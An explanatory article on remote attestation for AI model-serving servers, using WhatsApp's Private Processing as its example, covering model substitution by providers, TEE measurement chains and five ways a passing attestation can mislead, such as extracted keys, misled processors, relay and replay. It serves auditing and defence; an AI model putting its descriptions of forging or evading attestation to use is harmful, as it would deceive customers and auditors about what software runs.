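# Telling honest from forged attestations of deployed AI serving software

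## What an attestation of an AI service says and who checks it

Remote attestation lets one computer give another evidence of the software it has loaded. The first computer takes a cryptographic fingerprint of each program before running it, and its hardware signs the fingerprints with a key that nobody else should hold. The second computer checks the signature, compares the fingerprints with those it expects, and decides whether to proceed. Network operators use remote attestation to keep compromised devices off their networks, and AI companies have more recently applied it to the servers that run language models. The signed statement is called an attestation report, or a "quote" in Intel's terminology. For these servers, it covers the operating system, the inference software and, if the designers arranged for it, the model.

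Outsiders want attestations because they cannot otherwise see what an AI company's servers run. A customer pays for a named model, an auditor tests one version of it, and a regulator receives a description of the model and the filters around it. The provider can run something else the next day, and the output will still look plausible. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) calls this practice model substitution. Providers usually do it to save money. Serving the 70-billion-parameter Llama model under the name of the 405-billion one takes less GPU memory and computation. Serving a quantised copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits, also saves money and is harder to notice. Some substitution isn't fraudulent, as when a provider reroutes requests at peak load without telling anyone.

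It is hard to establish how often this happens. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited 24 endpoints of three unofficial resellers that claim to pass requests on to well-known models. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that compares the style of their answers with that of reference models. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a stylistic match supports a claim about the model behind an endpoint but doesn't prove it, and that poor scores can have other causes. We also can't infer much from resellers about the companies that build the models.

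Tests on answers alone also miss the subtler cases. When Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell full-precision models from quantised copies, accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance. A provider that recognises an auditor's questions can send those to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. *IMMACULATE* (2026) adds the case of a provider that overstates the number of tokens it bills for, which cannot be detected from the output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many stronger methods need internal activations or records of the computation, which hosted services do not provide.

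Attestation gets around this by taking evidence from inside the server, signed by hardware that the provider did not make. The slowdown looks tolerable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 and lost about 15% of throughput with a single request at a time and under 3% with 64 at once. Users must still trust the integrity of the hardware manufacturer, instead of the provider's honesty.

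### From firmware to weights

Much of what follows uses Private Processing as its example. WhatsApp uses this system to summarise unread messages and suggest wording on a server. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, promises that no one at the company can read the messages. Meta outlined the design in April 2025 and describes it in full in *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper now in its third edition (October 2026). The system runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The user's phone checks the attestation, and an outside company, Cloudflare, keeps a log of the software that Meta has released for the system.

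The question of which model is running also involves the rest of the serving stack, meaning everything that runs between a request and an answer. A change in any layer can alter the answers or falsify the evidence about the layers above it.

| Layer | Function | In Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Processor firmware and microcode | Operates the chip's own security features | AMD secure processor and EPYC CPU |
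| Virtual firmware | First code of the virtual machine; starts the kernel | A reduced version of stage0, from Google's Oak project |
| Kernel, its command line and initial RAM disk | Core of the operating system, its start-up options, and a small temporary file system | Linux 6.12 or later |
| Root file system | The rest of the operating system | CentOS 10, with the programs that load packages and request attestations |
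| GPU firmware and driver | Operate the GPU and its protected mode | NVIDIA H100 |
| Inference software | Loads the weights and computes answers | vLLM, in a container |
| Settings and prompts | Fix how the model behaves in this service | Container configuration, system prompts, thresholds for integrity checks |
| Weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | A language model in a file format that holds no executable code |

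Most of these layers start one another in sequence, from the first firmware to the inference software that loads the weights. This sequence is the loading chain. Attestation works by having each link in the chain measure the next before starting it.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short digest of fixed length, such as 256 bits for the common SHA-256. It is designed to make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same digest. Two people can therefore check whether their copies of a weights file of several hundred gigabytes match by comparing 64 hexadecimal characters, since changing one bit of the file would change the digest. A measurement is a digest that a machine takes of software or data before using it. A verifier that receives an unfamiliar digest can tell that the software or data differs from what it expected,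 but can't tell from the digest alone what that software or data is or does.

A digital signature ties a measurement to its source. The signer keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given person, company or chip. Certificates form chains. In AMD's, a root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies a key for each individual processor. The processor derives its key from its patch level (the version numbers of its security firmware and microcode) and a secret fused into the chip. A processor with old firmware therefore signs with a different key from the one it would use after an update, so its signatures cannot pass for those of an updated processor.

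The WhatsApp phone app has AMD's root key built into its code and checks the chain of certificates from there. A successful check establishes that someone holding a key certified for that chip and patch level signed the report, but not that the chip is the only holder. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, makes the company that hosts the machines responsible for guaranteeing that the hardware's private key has not leaked. That guarantee is not independent when the host is also the party under suspicion, as Meta would be if a regulator were checking it.

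### Trusted execution environments, confidentiality and integrity

The operator of an ordinary server controls everything on it, including the program that would take the measurements. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep the machine's own operator from reading or changing what runs in it. Private Processing uses a confidential virtual machine, which is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine with its own operating system. AMD's technology for this is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX.

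Under SEV-SNP, the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys it never gives to the hypervisor, the host software that manages virtual machines. It also keeps a table of who owns each memory page, so that a hostile hypervisor cannot swap pages, move them or restore old contents. Before the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the machine's initial memory contents into the launch digest, which it includes in every attestation report the machine later requests.

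The processor's protection does not cover the GPU, which is a separate device. NVIDIA's H100 has its own protected mode, in which the GPU checks and measures its firmware as it starts, shuts off debugging interfaces, and produces its own signed report. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine then exchanges data with the GPU over an encrypted channel.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, defines a TEE by the confidentiality of data, the integrity of data and the integrity of code. Confidentiality means that the operator cannot read the data, and integrity of code means that the stated software runs unaltered. A service can have one of these properties without another. If a provider swaps in a smaller model but keeps it inside the TEE, the customer's messages stay secret even though the customer has been deceived about the model. Confidentiality can also fail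 while the advertised software runs unaltered. The H100 does not encrypt NVLink, the connection that carries data between GPUs, so an eavesdropper with the right equipment could read user data there.

Meta built Private Processing for confidentiality. Pattern Labs and Anthropic likewise treat proof of which workload is running as optional for the user whose data the system protects. Without that proof the data may still be safe, but the user has to trust the model owner. A customer, auditor or regulator who wants to know what answers the requests is concerned mainly with integrity. They still need the signing keys to stay secret, because the evidence of integrity depends on those keys. But a leak of user messages, however serious, does not by itself make an attestation false.

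### Attester, verifier and the other roles

Five parties can take part in an attestation, and the usual names for them come from RFC 9334, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet protocols. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, as the RFC by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues is titled, defines each party by what it produces and consumes.

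- The attester produces evidence about itself. In Private Processing this is the confidential virtual machine together with AMD's secure processor.
- The verifier appraises the evidence under a policy and reaches a result. Here that is the WhatsApp client on the phone.
- The relying party acts on the result, for instance by sending data or refusing to. The same WhatsApp client does this.
- The endorser, typically a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to measure and sign. AMD does so through its certificates.
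- The reference value provider supplies the measurements that acceptable components should produce. Meta supplies the digests of its own software, which Cloudflare signs and logs; NVIDIA supplies the values for the GPU.

RFC 9334 allows one entity to hold several roles, as Meta does in this list. Meta writes the software being examined, supplies the values that count as correct, and writes the app that checks the software against them. AMD, NVIDIA and Cloudflare are separate companies, and in 2025 Meta also committed to publishing the source of its verification code. An auditor or regulator who wanted an independent verdict would need their own verifier and a reason besides Meta's word to accept the reference values.

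Meta has let outsiders examine the system. NCC Group (2025) reviewed the attested connection, the log proofs and the configuration of the virtual machines and GPUs, mainly by reading source code. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), a second review found 28 issues, eight of which could have let an attacker bypass the privacy guarantees. The faults were in Meta's implementation of the attestation design, which was in place throughout.

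Who verifies can also vary within one product. Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the documentation for an encrypted model-hosting service, describes two arrangements named in RFC 9334. On AMD machines, Cohere follows the background-check model. A proxy program on the customer's premises challenges the server, receives the raw evidence and appraises it, with NVIDIA's attestation service judging the GPU part. On Intel machines, Cohere follows the passport model. Intel's own attestation service appraises the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the customer's proxy checks. The customer then depends on Intel for both the chip and its appraisal, although Intel also offers proof that its service ran unmodified code. Cohere says that its own server code is open source and that anyone can rebuild it to confirm the expected measurements. If so, customers can learn which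 code a digest represents, which a signature alone cannot show.

### One report, from request to verdict

A WhatsApp user asks for a summary of unread messages. The phone connects through a relay that hides its network address from Meta, and a load balancer picks a server without access to the user's identity. The phone's first message contains an unpredictable number, called a nonce. If the server's answer includes the same nonce, that shows the answer is new.

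Inside the confidential virtual machine on that server, a program called the attestation agent creates a new key pair for the connection. It assembles a bundle containing the nonce, AMD's certificates and a set of transparency proofs, which are Cloudflare's signatures on the digests of the software and data that Meta has released. The agent hashes the public key and the bundle and passes both digests to AMD's secure processor. The processor puts them in a report with the launch digest, the patch level and the platform settings, and signs the report with the chip's key. The agent packs the report, the bundle and the public key into a certificate and sends it to the phone.

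The phone now checks, before it sends any message text:

1. that the signature on the report leads back through AMD's certificates to the root key in the app;
2. that the patch level is no lower than the app's minimum and the security settings match its policy;
3. that the report contains the digest of the public key in use on this connection, and the nonce that the phone sent;
4. that every required component has a valid Cloudflare signature of the right category, has not expired, and is absent from Meta's list of withdrawn releases.

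If any check fails, the phone refuses the connection. If they all pass, that is evidence that an AMD-certified processor at an acceptable patch level started a virtual machine with a logged digest, and that this machine holds the key at the other end of the connection. This conclusion assumes that the chip's key never left the chip and that the measured software did its part of the checking correctly.

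The second assumption matters a great deal because the machine that the phone has checked does not run the language model. It runs the orchestrator, a service that passes the request to other confidential virtual machines, called predictors, which run the model. The orchestrator requires an attestation from each predictor. For patch levels and timestamps, it applies its own requirements or the phone's, whichever are stricter. Each virtual machine that uses a GPU checks the GPU's report at startup and shuts down if the values do not match NVIDIA's. The phone therefore relies on other programs to check the model and the GPU. A user who turns on WhatsApp's transparency reports can export the attestation data for all the machines that processed a request and have someone else examine it. That examiner can study the published binaries whose digests are logged. Meta keeps the weights and system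 prompts private, so their digests can show an outsider that a predictor loaded a particular file, but not which model the file contains.

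## How a passing attestation can be false

An attacker can't simply edit an attestation report on its way to the verifier. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) explains that on AMD machines, the confidential virtual machine requests its report over an encrypted channel that the hypervisor cannot read or modify, and the signature covers all of the report's other fields.

A verifier that accepts a report concludes that the expected software is answering its requests. This conclusion follows only if the chip alone holds its signing key and has measured the software correctly. The report must also describe the current state of the machine at the other end of the connection, and the measurements must cover everything that affects the answers. Any of these conditions can fail while the report still passes.

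### Five cases

| Case | What the verifier sees | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted key: someone signs invented measurements with a stolen key | A valid signature, the expected measurements and the verifier's own nonce | Revocation of the key; a list of machines known to be in safe hands; tests of the model's answers |
| Misled processor: a genuine chip signs a false measurement | The same, from a chip that really is in the server | A higher minimum patch level, once the vendor has a fix; tests of the model's answers |
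| Wrong machine: the report is true of another computer | A true report about a machine that the client is not talking to | A check that ties the report to the secrets of this connection |
| Outdated report: the report was true earlier | A true report about a past state | A nonce, if the whole report is old; restarting and measuring again, if only the measurement is old |
| Omission: the report leaves out something that matters | A true and current report that covers less than the verifier supposes | A review of what the machine measures and what it does not; tests of the model's answers |

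Only the extracted key involves outright forgery. An extracted key is a genuine signing key that someone has copied out of the hardware meant to hold it, and whoever has it can sign any measurements they like on an ordinary computer. *Insecure Until Proven Updated* (2019) described how, with an early version of AMD's technology, a cloud provider that had extracted one key could pose as a protected platform even if its servers had no such protection. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues signed arbitrary reports with a key from a recent Intel server that had Intel's highest trust status. Keys can also leak before a chip is sold. The IETF's *RFC 9334* points out that if a manufacturer generates a key outside the device and copies it in, the factory has to keep it secret too.

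A processor can be misled into signing something untrue even if its key hasn't been stolen. Under RFC 9334, designers should isolate the component that takes the measurements from the software it measures, but an attacker can compromise something that isolation depends on. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) got an AMD processor to report the digest of a harmless virtual machine while it was running an altered one. A list of trusted machines would not have helped, because the report came from the expected machine.

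In the other three cases, every statement in the report is true, but the verifier draws the wrong conclusion from it. A relay attack makes a client accept a genuine report from a machine other than the one it is talking to. For instance, a dishonest provider could use one honest server to produce reports and another server to answer requests. It is also possible for only part of the evidence to come from elsewhere, as when Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA GPU attestation from a different computer as their own. The IETF's *SEAT Use Cases* (2026), a draft on attested connections, calls tying the evidence to the connection "paramount" for every use it considers.

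A report can be outdated in two ways. In a replay, the attacker presents an old report as new. *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023) gives the example of an intruder who overwrites a machine's stored report with one from an earlier boot. A nonce exposes this, since the old report can't contain it. The second way is for a newly signed report to contain old values, which RFC 9334 notes a machine may have produced long before signing them. For example, when a virtual machine has been running for three months, its next report combines a new signature with a three-month-old AMD launch digest. Schlüter and colleagues also switched on a debugging mode in a machine that had already attested, which let the host read and write its memory. A guest that attests only at the start cannot detect such a change. The latest version of AMD's report format partly addresses this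 kind of problem by recording which vulnerability mitigations were active at launch and which are active when the machine requests the report.

An attestation can be false because the measurement leaves something out, which requires no attack on the hardware. If the measurement does not cover the model's weights, a provider can change them without changing the report. Some of the tables that a host passes to a virtual machine at startup can also contain executable code, and some cloud platforms do not measure them. AMD also lets the virtual machine add 64 bytes to its own report, which usually hold the digest of the connection's public key. The processor signs these bytes without interpreting them. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* that the report can therefore authenticate the public key without showing how the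 machine generated the private one, or that nobody else has it. They mention a fault in some AMD Zen 5 processors, which could return numbers that were not random enough while signalling success. An attacker might be able to guess a key made from such numbers, and the report would look the same.

*RATS Security Considerations* (Sardar, 2026) lists replay and relay among the attacks on attestation. Protocol designers can prevent both by changing what the machine signs and when, but such changes don't help against a stolen key, and their proofs usually assume that no key has been stolen. For example, *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) describes a system that uses Intel hardware to help attest virtual machines on AMD hardware, and uses the proof tool Tamarin to verify that the resulting reports are authentic. The main result holds unless the attacker has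 compromised Intel's root of trust, AMD's root of trust, the Intel component that signs on that platform, or the security processor in that particular AMD chip. The proof is sound, but it doesn't cover these cases, which are the ones that worry an auditor who suspects the machine's owner.

### How much a passing report should change a verifier's mind

Since a dishonest server can sometimes pass, a pass is evidence of honesty and not proof of it. Its strength depends on how much more often honest servers pass than dishonest ones. Call a serving stack honest if it is what the verifier takes the report to describe, and dishonest if it differs in a way that matters. The likelihood ratio L is then

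L = P(pass | honest stack) / P(pass | dishonest stack)

and Bayes' rule gives the effect of a pass on the verifier's opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × L

As a hypothetical example, suppose an auditor is initially 90% confident that a provider's stack is honest, which is odds of 9 to 1. If honest stacks always pass and dishonest ones pass 5% of the time, the likelihood ratio L is 1 / 0.05 = 20. A pass then raises the odds to 180 to 1, or about 99.4% confidence. If dishonest stacks also always pass, L is 1, and the auditor is still 90% confident after checking every certificate and digest.

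The bottom of the fraction matters far more than the top. If honest stacks passed only 90% of the time, perhaps because some run old firmware, L would fall from 20 to 18 and the auditor would still end up at about 99.4%. But a failed check would no longer prove that something is wrong, as it does when honest stacks always pass. With honest stacks failing 10% of the time and dishonest ones 95% of the time, a failure would lower the auditor's confidence from 90% to about 49%, which is a good reason to investigate but not to accuse anyone.

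How much a second pass adds also depends on why dishonest stacks pass 5% of the time. If each of them has an independent one-in-20 chance of passing on every attempt, two passes in a row give L = 400 and a confidence of about 99.97%. If instead one dishonest provider in 20 has an extracted key and always passes, while the other 19 always fail, the second pass adds nothing, because after the first pass all of the auditor's remaining doubt is about providers with a key. I think this second case is much closer to the real situation, because an attacker either has the means of getting past attestation or doesn't.

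*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of model services, cites one possible source for the prior odds. In mid-2024, Gao and colleagues audited nine commercial providers of four Llama models, and 11 of the 31 endpoints gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Someone who read that as 11 dishonest endpoints would start with odds of 20 to 11 that an endpoint is honest, or about 65%, and a pass with L = 20 would raise that to about 97%.

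Several things count against that reading. The audit is more than two years old, and it compared outputs without establishing why they differed. Providers who offer attestation are also not a random sample. Zhou and colleagues note that customers can't switch on a TEE or check its attestation unless the provider gives them access. Many providers with something to hide will presumably not do so, which makes an offer of attestation mildly reassuring, but a provider who knows how to pass dishonestly has a strong incentive to offer it.

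### Why the report itself cannot reveal a stolen key

A verifier can't improve L by examining the report more closely if the forger has an extracted key and is careful.

Take a forger who has the key of a particular chip and wants a report with exactly the contents that an honest server with that chip would send. An AMD report is only about a kilobyte long, and the forger can fill in every field, including the chip's identifier and whatever ties the report to the verifier's nonce. To sign the contents, an honest chip computes

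σ = Sign(k, m, r)

where σ is the signature, k the private key, m the contents and r some fresh random bits. The forger runs the same function with the same k and the same m, and draws r in the same way. The two signatures may differ from each other, as would two signatures by the honest chip, but nothing in either makes it more likely to be the forger's. Any test that the verifier applies to m and σ will therefore pass honest and forged reports at the same rate. For these forgers, L = 1.

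To detect the forgery, the verifier needs information from outside the report, such as that the key has leaked or that the chip belongs to a company in another country. The report includes the chip's identifier, but that is useful only to someone with a list to compare it with. Better statistics or a longer report would not help, because the forger would fill in the extra fields too. A nonce would not help either, because the forger receives it with the request.

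The argument assumes that a forged attestation has the same contents as an honest one, but a careless forger may get them wrong. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel report with nonsensical measurements. Intel's verification accepted it at the highest trust level because the signature was valid. Any verifier that compared the measurements with reference values would have rejected it. A forger might also state a patch level that doesn't match the one in the chip's certificate, or leave out fields that a newer report format requires.

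Checking for such errors is worthwhile because it takes almost no effort, but passing the checks shows only that any forger avoided those particular mistakes. Where the verification code is public, as Meta has promised for Private Processing, a forger can also run it on the report before sending it. An auditor who catches clumsy forgeries therefore learns little about how many skilful ones passed.

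How much a report field reveals can also depend on whether the attacker has the processor's signing key. The e-vTPM design mentioned above keeps its security keys in a small program that runs at the highest of several privilege levels inside the virtual machine. An intruder who has taken over the operating system can ask the processor for a genuine report and try to pass it off as that program's. But the processor writes the requester's privilege level into the report, and the intruder's level is lower, so a verifier that reads this field will catch the substitution. An attacker who has extracted the signing key could forge a report that lists the highest level.

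### What each kind of attacker can bring about

So the report format alone isn't enough to determine L, because the same passing report can be strong evidence against one suspect and worthless against another.

An outside intruder has broken into a virtual machine or controls part of the network, but does not control the host or have access to the hardware. They can try to replay or relay genuine reports. Sardar and colleagues argue that many current designs are open to relay attacks without any physical access, although their paper is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed. The intruder may also find an omission that someone else left, but normally cannot mislead the processor or extract its key. If the verifier ties reports to the connection properly, few intruders will pass and L will be high.

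The operator controls the host software, and AMD designed SEV-SNP to withstand such an attacker. In *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, a presentation for AMD, Powell (2022) says an untrusted cloud provider might run a malicious hypervisor, install malicious devices, misconfigure the platform, or start the virtual machine from an altered image. AMD trusts the provider only to keep the machine available. A report should expose an altered image, because the launch digest would change. *FABRICKED* matters because its attacker needed only the hypervisor and the motherboard's firmware, both of which AMD expects an operator to control. An operator can also relay reports between its own machines. But an operator that also writes the serving software, as Meta does, has the much easier option of leaving something out of the measurements, since it decides what the machine measures.

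An attacker with physical access to a chip can extract its attestation key and use it to forge reports that pass, and the chip makers do not promise to prevent this. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP and that no mitigations are planned. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a notice about the same research, maintains the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. The attacker does not need access to the server in question. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), researchers extracted keys from AMD processors of the first three Zen generations, and they stress that a single chip of the right kind, anywhere, is enough to produce valid reports. Security at the data centre therefore does not stop an attacker who buys such a chip and extracts its key elsewhere.

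For an AI service, it matters a great deal who owns the building. A company that runs its models on its own servers is both the operator and the party with physical access, so a customer who suspects it has to consider all five cases. A company that rents servers from a cloud provider can't easily open them up, so it would need the provider's help or a key from elsewhere to forge an attestation. The attestation report doesn't show which situation applies. The Ritual engineer says he can run Google's published cloud firmware in his basement and get an Intel attestation that looks exactly like one from a Google data centre.

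He also argues that guards and biometric locks are a real obstacle, because tampering with a server in a large data centre involves many people and is hard to hide. He worries more about attacks that are easier to hide, such as those by one privileged insider or by a government that compels the cloud provider to cooperate in secret. He also suggests that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the chips they sell, which a government could demand as well. He calls this speculative and offers no direct evidence. If it were true, an attacker could obtain the key without ever touching a chip.

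Intel advises people who rely on attestation to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected. It adds that owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. Chuang and colleagues suggest checking where the hardware is, or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. A list of approved processors would restore some of the value of a passing attestation, because a forger would need the key of a processor on the list, not just a key extracted from a second-hand chip.

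## How the loading chain is measured, link by link

Even a genuine chip whose key has never leaked measures very little of a serving stack. It hashes the first software that a confidential virtual machine will run, and each program must then measure the next. A verifier's confidence in the inference software, which loads last, therefore depends on every program before it.

### A start-up on AMD processors

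To start a confidential virtual machine, the host hands the machine's initial memory to AMD's secure processor. In Private Processing, this memory includes the virtual firmware (stage0) and hashes of the Linux kernel, the kernel's command line, and the initial RAM disk (initrd), all of which the firmware will need next. The secure processor hashes the memory page by page into the launch digest, along with details such as each page's address. It then finalizes the digest and lets the machine run.

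Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025) sets out what happens next:

1. Stage0 receives the kernel, command line and initrd from the host and checks them against the hashes in its memory.
2. The initrd contains a SHA-256 hash of the root file system and checks the root file system against it.
3. A package loader in the root file system takes packages from a folder that it shares with the host. It hashes each package and compares the result with a manifest and with Cloudflare's signed log entries.
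4. The attestation agent, which is also in the root file system, checks the application's container image and configuration. The container then starts the inference software, which loads the weights.

Machines with a GPU also check the GPU's own report along the way.

The launch digest covers more of this sequence than just the firmware. To start a different kernel, an attacker needs a different hash in the initial memory, which changes the launch digest. A different root file system needs a different initrd, whose hash is also in the initial memory, so the digest changes too. A verifier can check a whole operating system against this one digest because each measured item contains the hash of the next.

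The containers are an exception because Meta updates them separately from the base system, so it can't fix their hashes in the initial memory. Instead, their digests reach the verifier in the agent's bundle, and the bundle's hash goes into the 64 free bytes of the report. The secure processor signs that hash without checking the containers, so a verifier relies on the package loader and the agent for those digests. The launch digest covers the code of both.

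Tinfoil, a company that runs language models in confidential virtual machines, includes the containers in the first measurement as well. A public configuration file lists the container images, the version of the virtual machine and a hash for the weights. Tinfoil puts the SHA-256 hash of this file in the kernel command line, and the machine checks the file on its disk against that hash as it starts. Changing a container means changing the file, which changes the command line and therefore the measurement. Verifiers have to learn about a new measurement after every update to the application, however small.

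### The same start-up on Intel processors

Intel TDX reports one fixed measurement and four runtime measurement registers. The fixed measurement, MRTD, is the counterpart of AMD's launch digest. The TDX module, a protected program from Intel, computes it from the virtual machine's initial memory and fixes it before the machine starts. The four registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero. Software inside the virtual machine can add measurements to them at any time, but can't reset them or choose their values. All five values are 384 bits long and appear in every quote.

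| What the machine loads | AMD SEV-SNP, as in Private Processing | Intel TDX, by the usual convention |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | Launch digest | MRTD |
| Hardware tables supplied by the host | Launch digest, through an expected hash | RTMR0 |
| Kernel | Launch digest, through an expected hash | RTMR1 |
| Kernel command line and initrd | Launch digest, through expected hashes | RTMR2 |
| Root file system | Launch digest, through a hash in the initrd | RTMR2, if the initrd or command line contains its hash |
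| Containers and inference software | The report's 64 free bytes, through the agent's bundle | RTMR3, if the designers use it |

The right-hand column shows a convention among firmware and boot loader developers, and details vary. The processor has no information about what a measurement refers to, and the guest's kernel can add any value to any of the four registers. A verifier therefore has to know how a particular system uses them.

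Registers suit software that changes often, because a machine can record whatever it loads without anyone fixing the hash in advance. AMD's SEV-SNP has no such registers, but designers can add them by running a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most PCs, in a more privileged part of the virtual machine.

### Extending a register and replaying the log

Software can change a measurement register only by extending it, according to the rule

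R_new = H(R_old || m)

where R_old is the register's current value, m is the new measurement, and || means writing one after the other. H is a hash function, which for TDX is SHA-384. The new value depends on every measurement so far and on their order.

The rule is easier to follow with three-digit digests. In this example, the stand-in for H joins R_old and m into a six-digit number, multiplies it by 7, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The firmware measures the kernel as 412, the kernel measures a loading agent as 158, and the agent measures the inference software as 903. For simplicity, all three measurements go into one register.

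| Program that measures | What it measures | m | R_old and m joined | R_new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Kernel | 412 | 000412 | 890 |
| Kernel | Agent | 158 | 890158 | 853 |
| Agent | Inference software | 903 | 853903 | 306 |

The hardware signs only the final value, 306, and a verifier can't tell from that value alone what was loaded. The machine therefore sends an event log, which lists the measurements in order. The verifier replays the log by starting from 000, applying the rule to each entry in turn, and checking that the result is the signed 306. It then compares each entry with the reference values for an acceptable kernel, agent and inference program. The log needs no signature because changing any of its digests would change the result of the replay.

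Suppose an attacker has replaced the kernel with one whose digest is 777. Before starting this kernel, the firmware extends the register with 777, giving 454. The altered kernel can then load any software while reporting the expected 158 and 903, and the register ends at 451. If the attacker supplies a log with the expected entries, 412, 158 and 903, replaying it gives 306, which doesn't match the signed 451. If the log instead has the true first entry, replaying it gives 451, but the verifier finds the digest 777 in the log and rejects the kernel.

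The altered kernel could escape detection by extending the register with a value that brought it back to 853, the value it would have held after two honest steps. With the stand-in function, such a value is easy to find, and 469 works. With SHA-384, an attacker would need something like 2^384 attempts to find one, far more than any computer could make.

Replay protects the digests in the log but not necessarily the descriptions beside them. An attacker can often change an entry's description without affecting the register, so a verifier should identify a program by its digest and ignore the log's description.

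Checking AMD's launch digest doesn't require a log, because the same initial memory, loaded in the same way, always produces the same digest. Anyone with a copy of the image can compute the digest and compare it with the reported one.

### Why a compromised loader cannot hide itself

The altered kernel in the example was detectable because the firmware measured it before it could run. The same reasoning extends by induction to a loading chain of any length.

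A program is honest here if it measures the next program before starting it and records the true digest. If the processor is honest and every digest in the report belongs to an honest program, then every program in the chain is honest, up to and including the inference software. The processor recorded the true digest of the first program, so that program is honest. The first program therefore recorded the true digest of the second, which must also be honest, and the same reasoning applies to each later program.

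If the chain contains a dishonest program, everything before the first one is honest, so that program's true digest went into the register or the launch digest before it ran. It can misreport everything that comes after it, but it can't remove its own entry. A verifier should therefore read the log from the beginning and disregard everything after the first unacceptable digest. The entries before that digest are unaffected, so an unknown program makes more of the log worthless the earlier it appears.

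Much the same argument applies when measured items contain the hashes of later ones, as in Private Processing. An attacker who alters the root file system has to get past the initrd's check. Removing that check changes the initrd, which stage0 rejects. Removing stage0's check changes stage0, and the secure processor has already hashed stage0 into the launch digest.

The chain of measurements rests on assumptions that can fail. The processor must be trustworthy, because nothing earlier can measure it. Each program that runs must be the one the previous program measured, and must not change afterward. A program with an acceptable digest must also work as intended whatever input the host gives it. Most of the boot problems that auditors found in Private Processing concerned this last assumption.

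### Recording software and refusing it

In measured boot, the machine records a digest of each program it loads but does not block programs that have been altered. It will start an altered kernel and then sign a report containing that kernel's digest, so a verifier has to read the report and refuse to connect. In secure boot, each program checks the signature or hash of the next one and does not start it if the check fails.

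Refusing to load software without a valid signature protects even clients that never look at an attestation. But an outsider can't tell that this check is in place unless something has measured the program that performs it. The check also accepts everything the key's owner has ever signed, which may include an old release with a known vulnerability or a special version made for one customer. Measurement shows which release is running. Secure boot alone is worth little to an auditor who suspects the provider, because the provider usually holds the signing key.

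Private Processing uses both. Its loaders stop at a mismatch, and the client can identify those loaders from the launch digest. NCC Group's *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a further check at the start. Meta uses AMD's Identity Block, a signed statement of the launch digest that a virtual machine should have, and AMD's firmware refuses to start a machine that doesn't match. The block also sets a policy that forbids debugging the machine or moving it to another host, and this policy appears in the attestation report. A client still has to check the report, because the host supplies the Identity Block and a dishonest host could start a machine without one.

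The kernel can load more code after start-up as modules, such as device drivers. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta's kernel did not require modules to be signed. An unsigned module would have had the kernel's full powers. Because modules load after the launch, it would not have changed the launch digest. The auditors compared the kernel's configuration with the recommendations of the Kernel Self-Protection Project, which publishes security settings for Linux, and listed this and many other gaps. Meta then adopted all the recommended settings except those that would have slowed the system a lot for little or no extra security. It now says that GPU drivers are the only additional modules its kernel loads.

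### Two audits of the loading chain

The fullest public evidence on how these assumptions hold up in a real AI service comes from two audits that Meta commissioned before it launched Private Processing. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports on the audit by Trail of Bits. Six consultants spent a combined 12 weeks on it in February 2025, with two weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They had the source code and access to working machines, and they tested what happened when they started virtual machines with modified hypervisors, disk images and initrds. They assumed the attackers were Meta's own staff, with physical access to the servers.

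Of the team's 28 findings, eight were high severity, four medium, four low and 12 informational. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly addressed four. The remaining eight are low severity or informational. Meta fixed six of the high-severity issues and partly addressed the other two, which concern the identity of the processors and whether outsiders can rebuild the software.

NCC Group's audit was longer, at 115 person-days, and produced 21 findings, none above medium risk. By the end, Meta had fixed 16 and accepted the risk of four, and one was waiting for planned work.

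Neither audit establishes whether the first link is sound. Hess and colleagues did not attempt physical attacks or review AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, so they had to assume the processor was trustworthy. If an attacker subverts the processor, as in *FABRICKED*, the induction fails at its base case, even if all the later programs behave perfectly.

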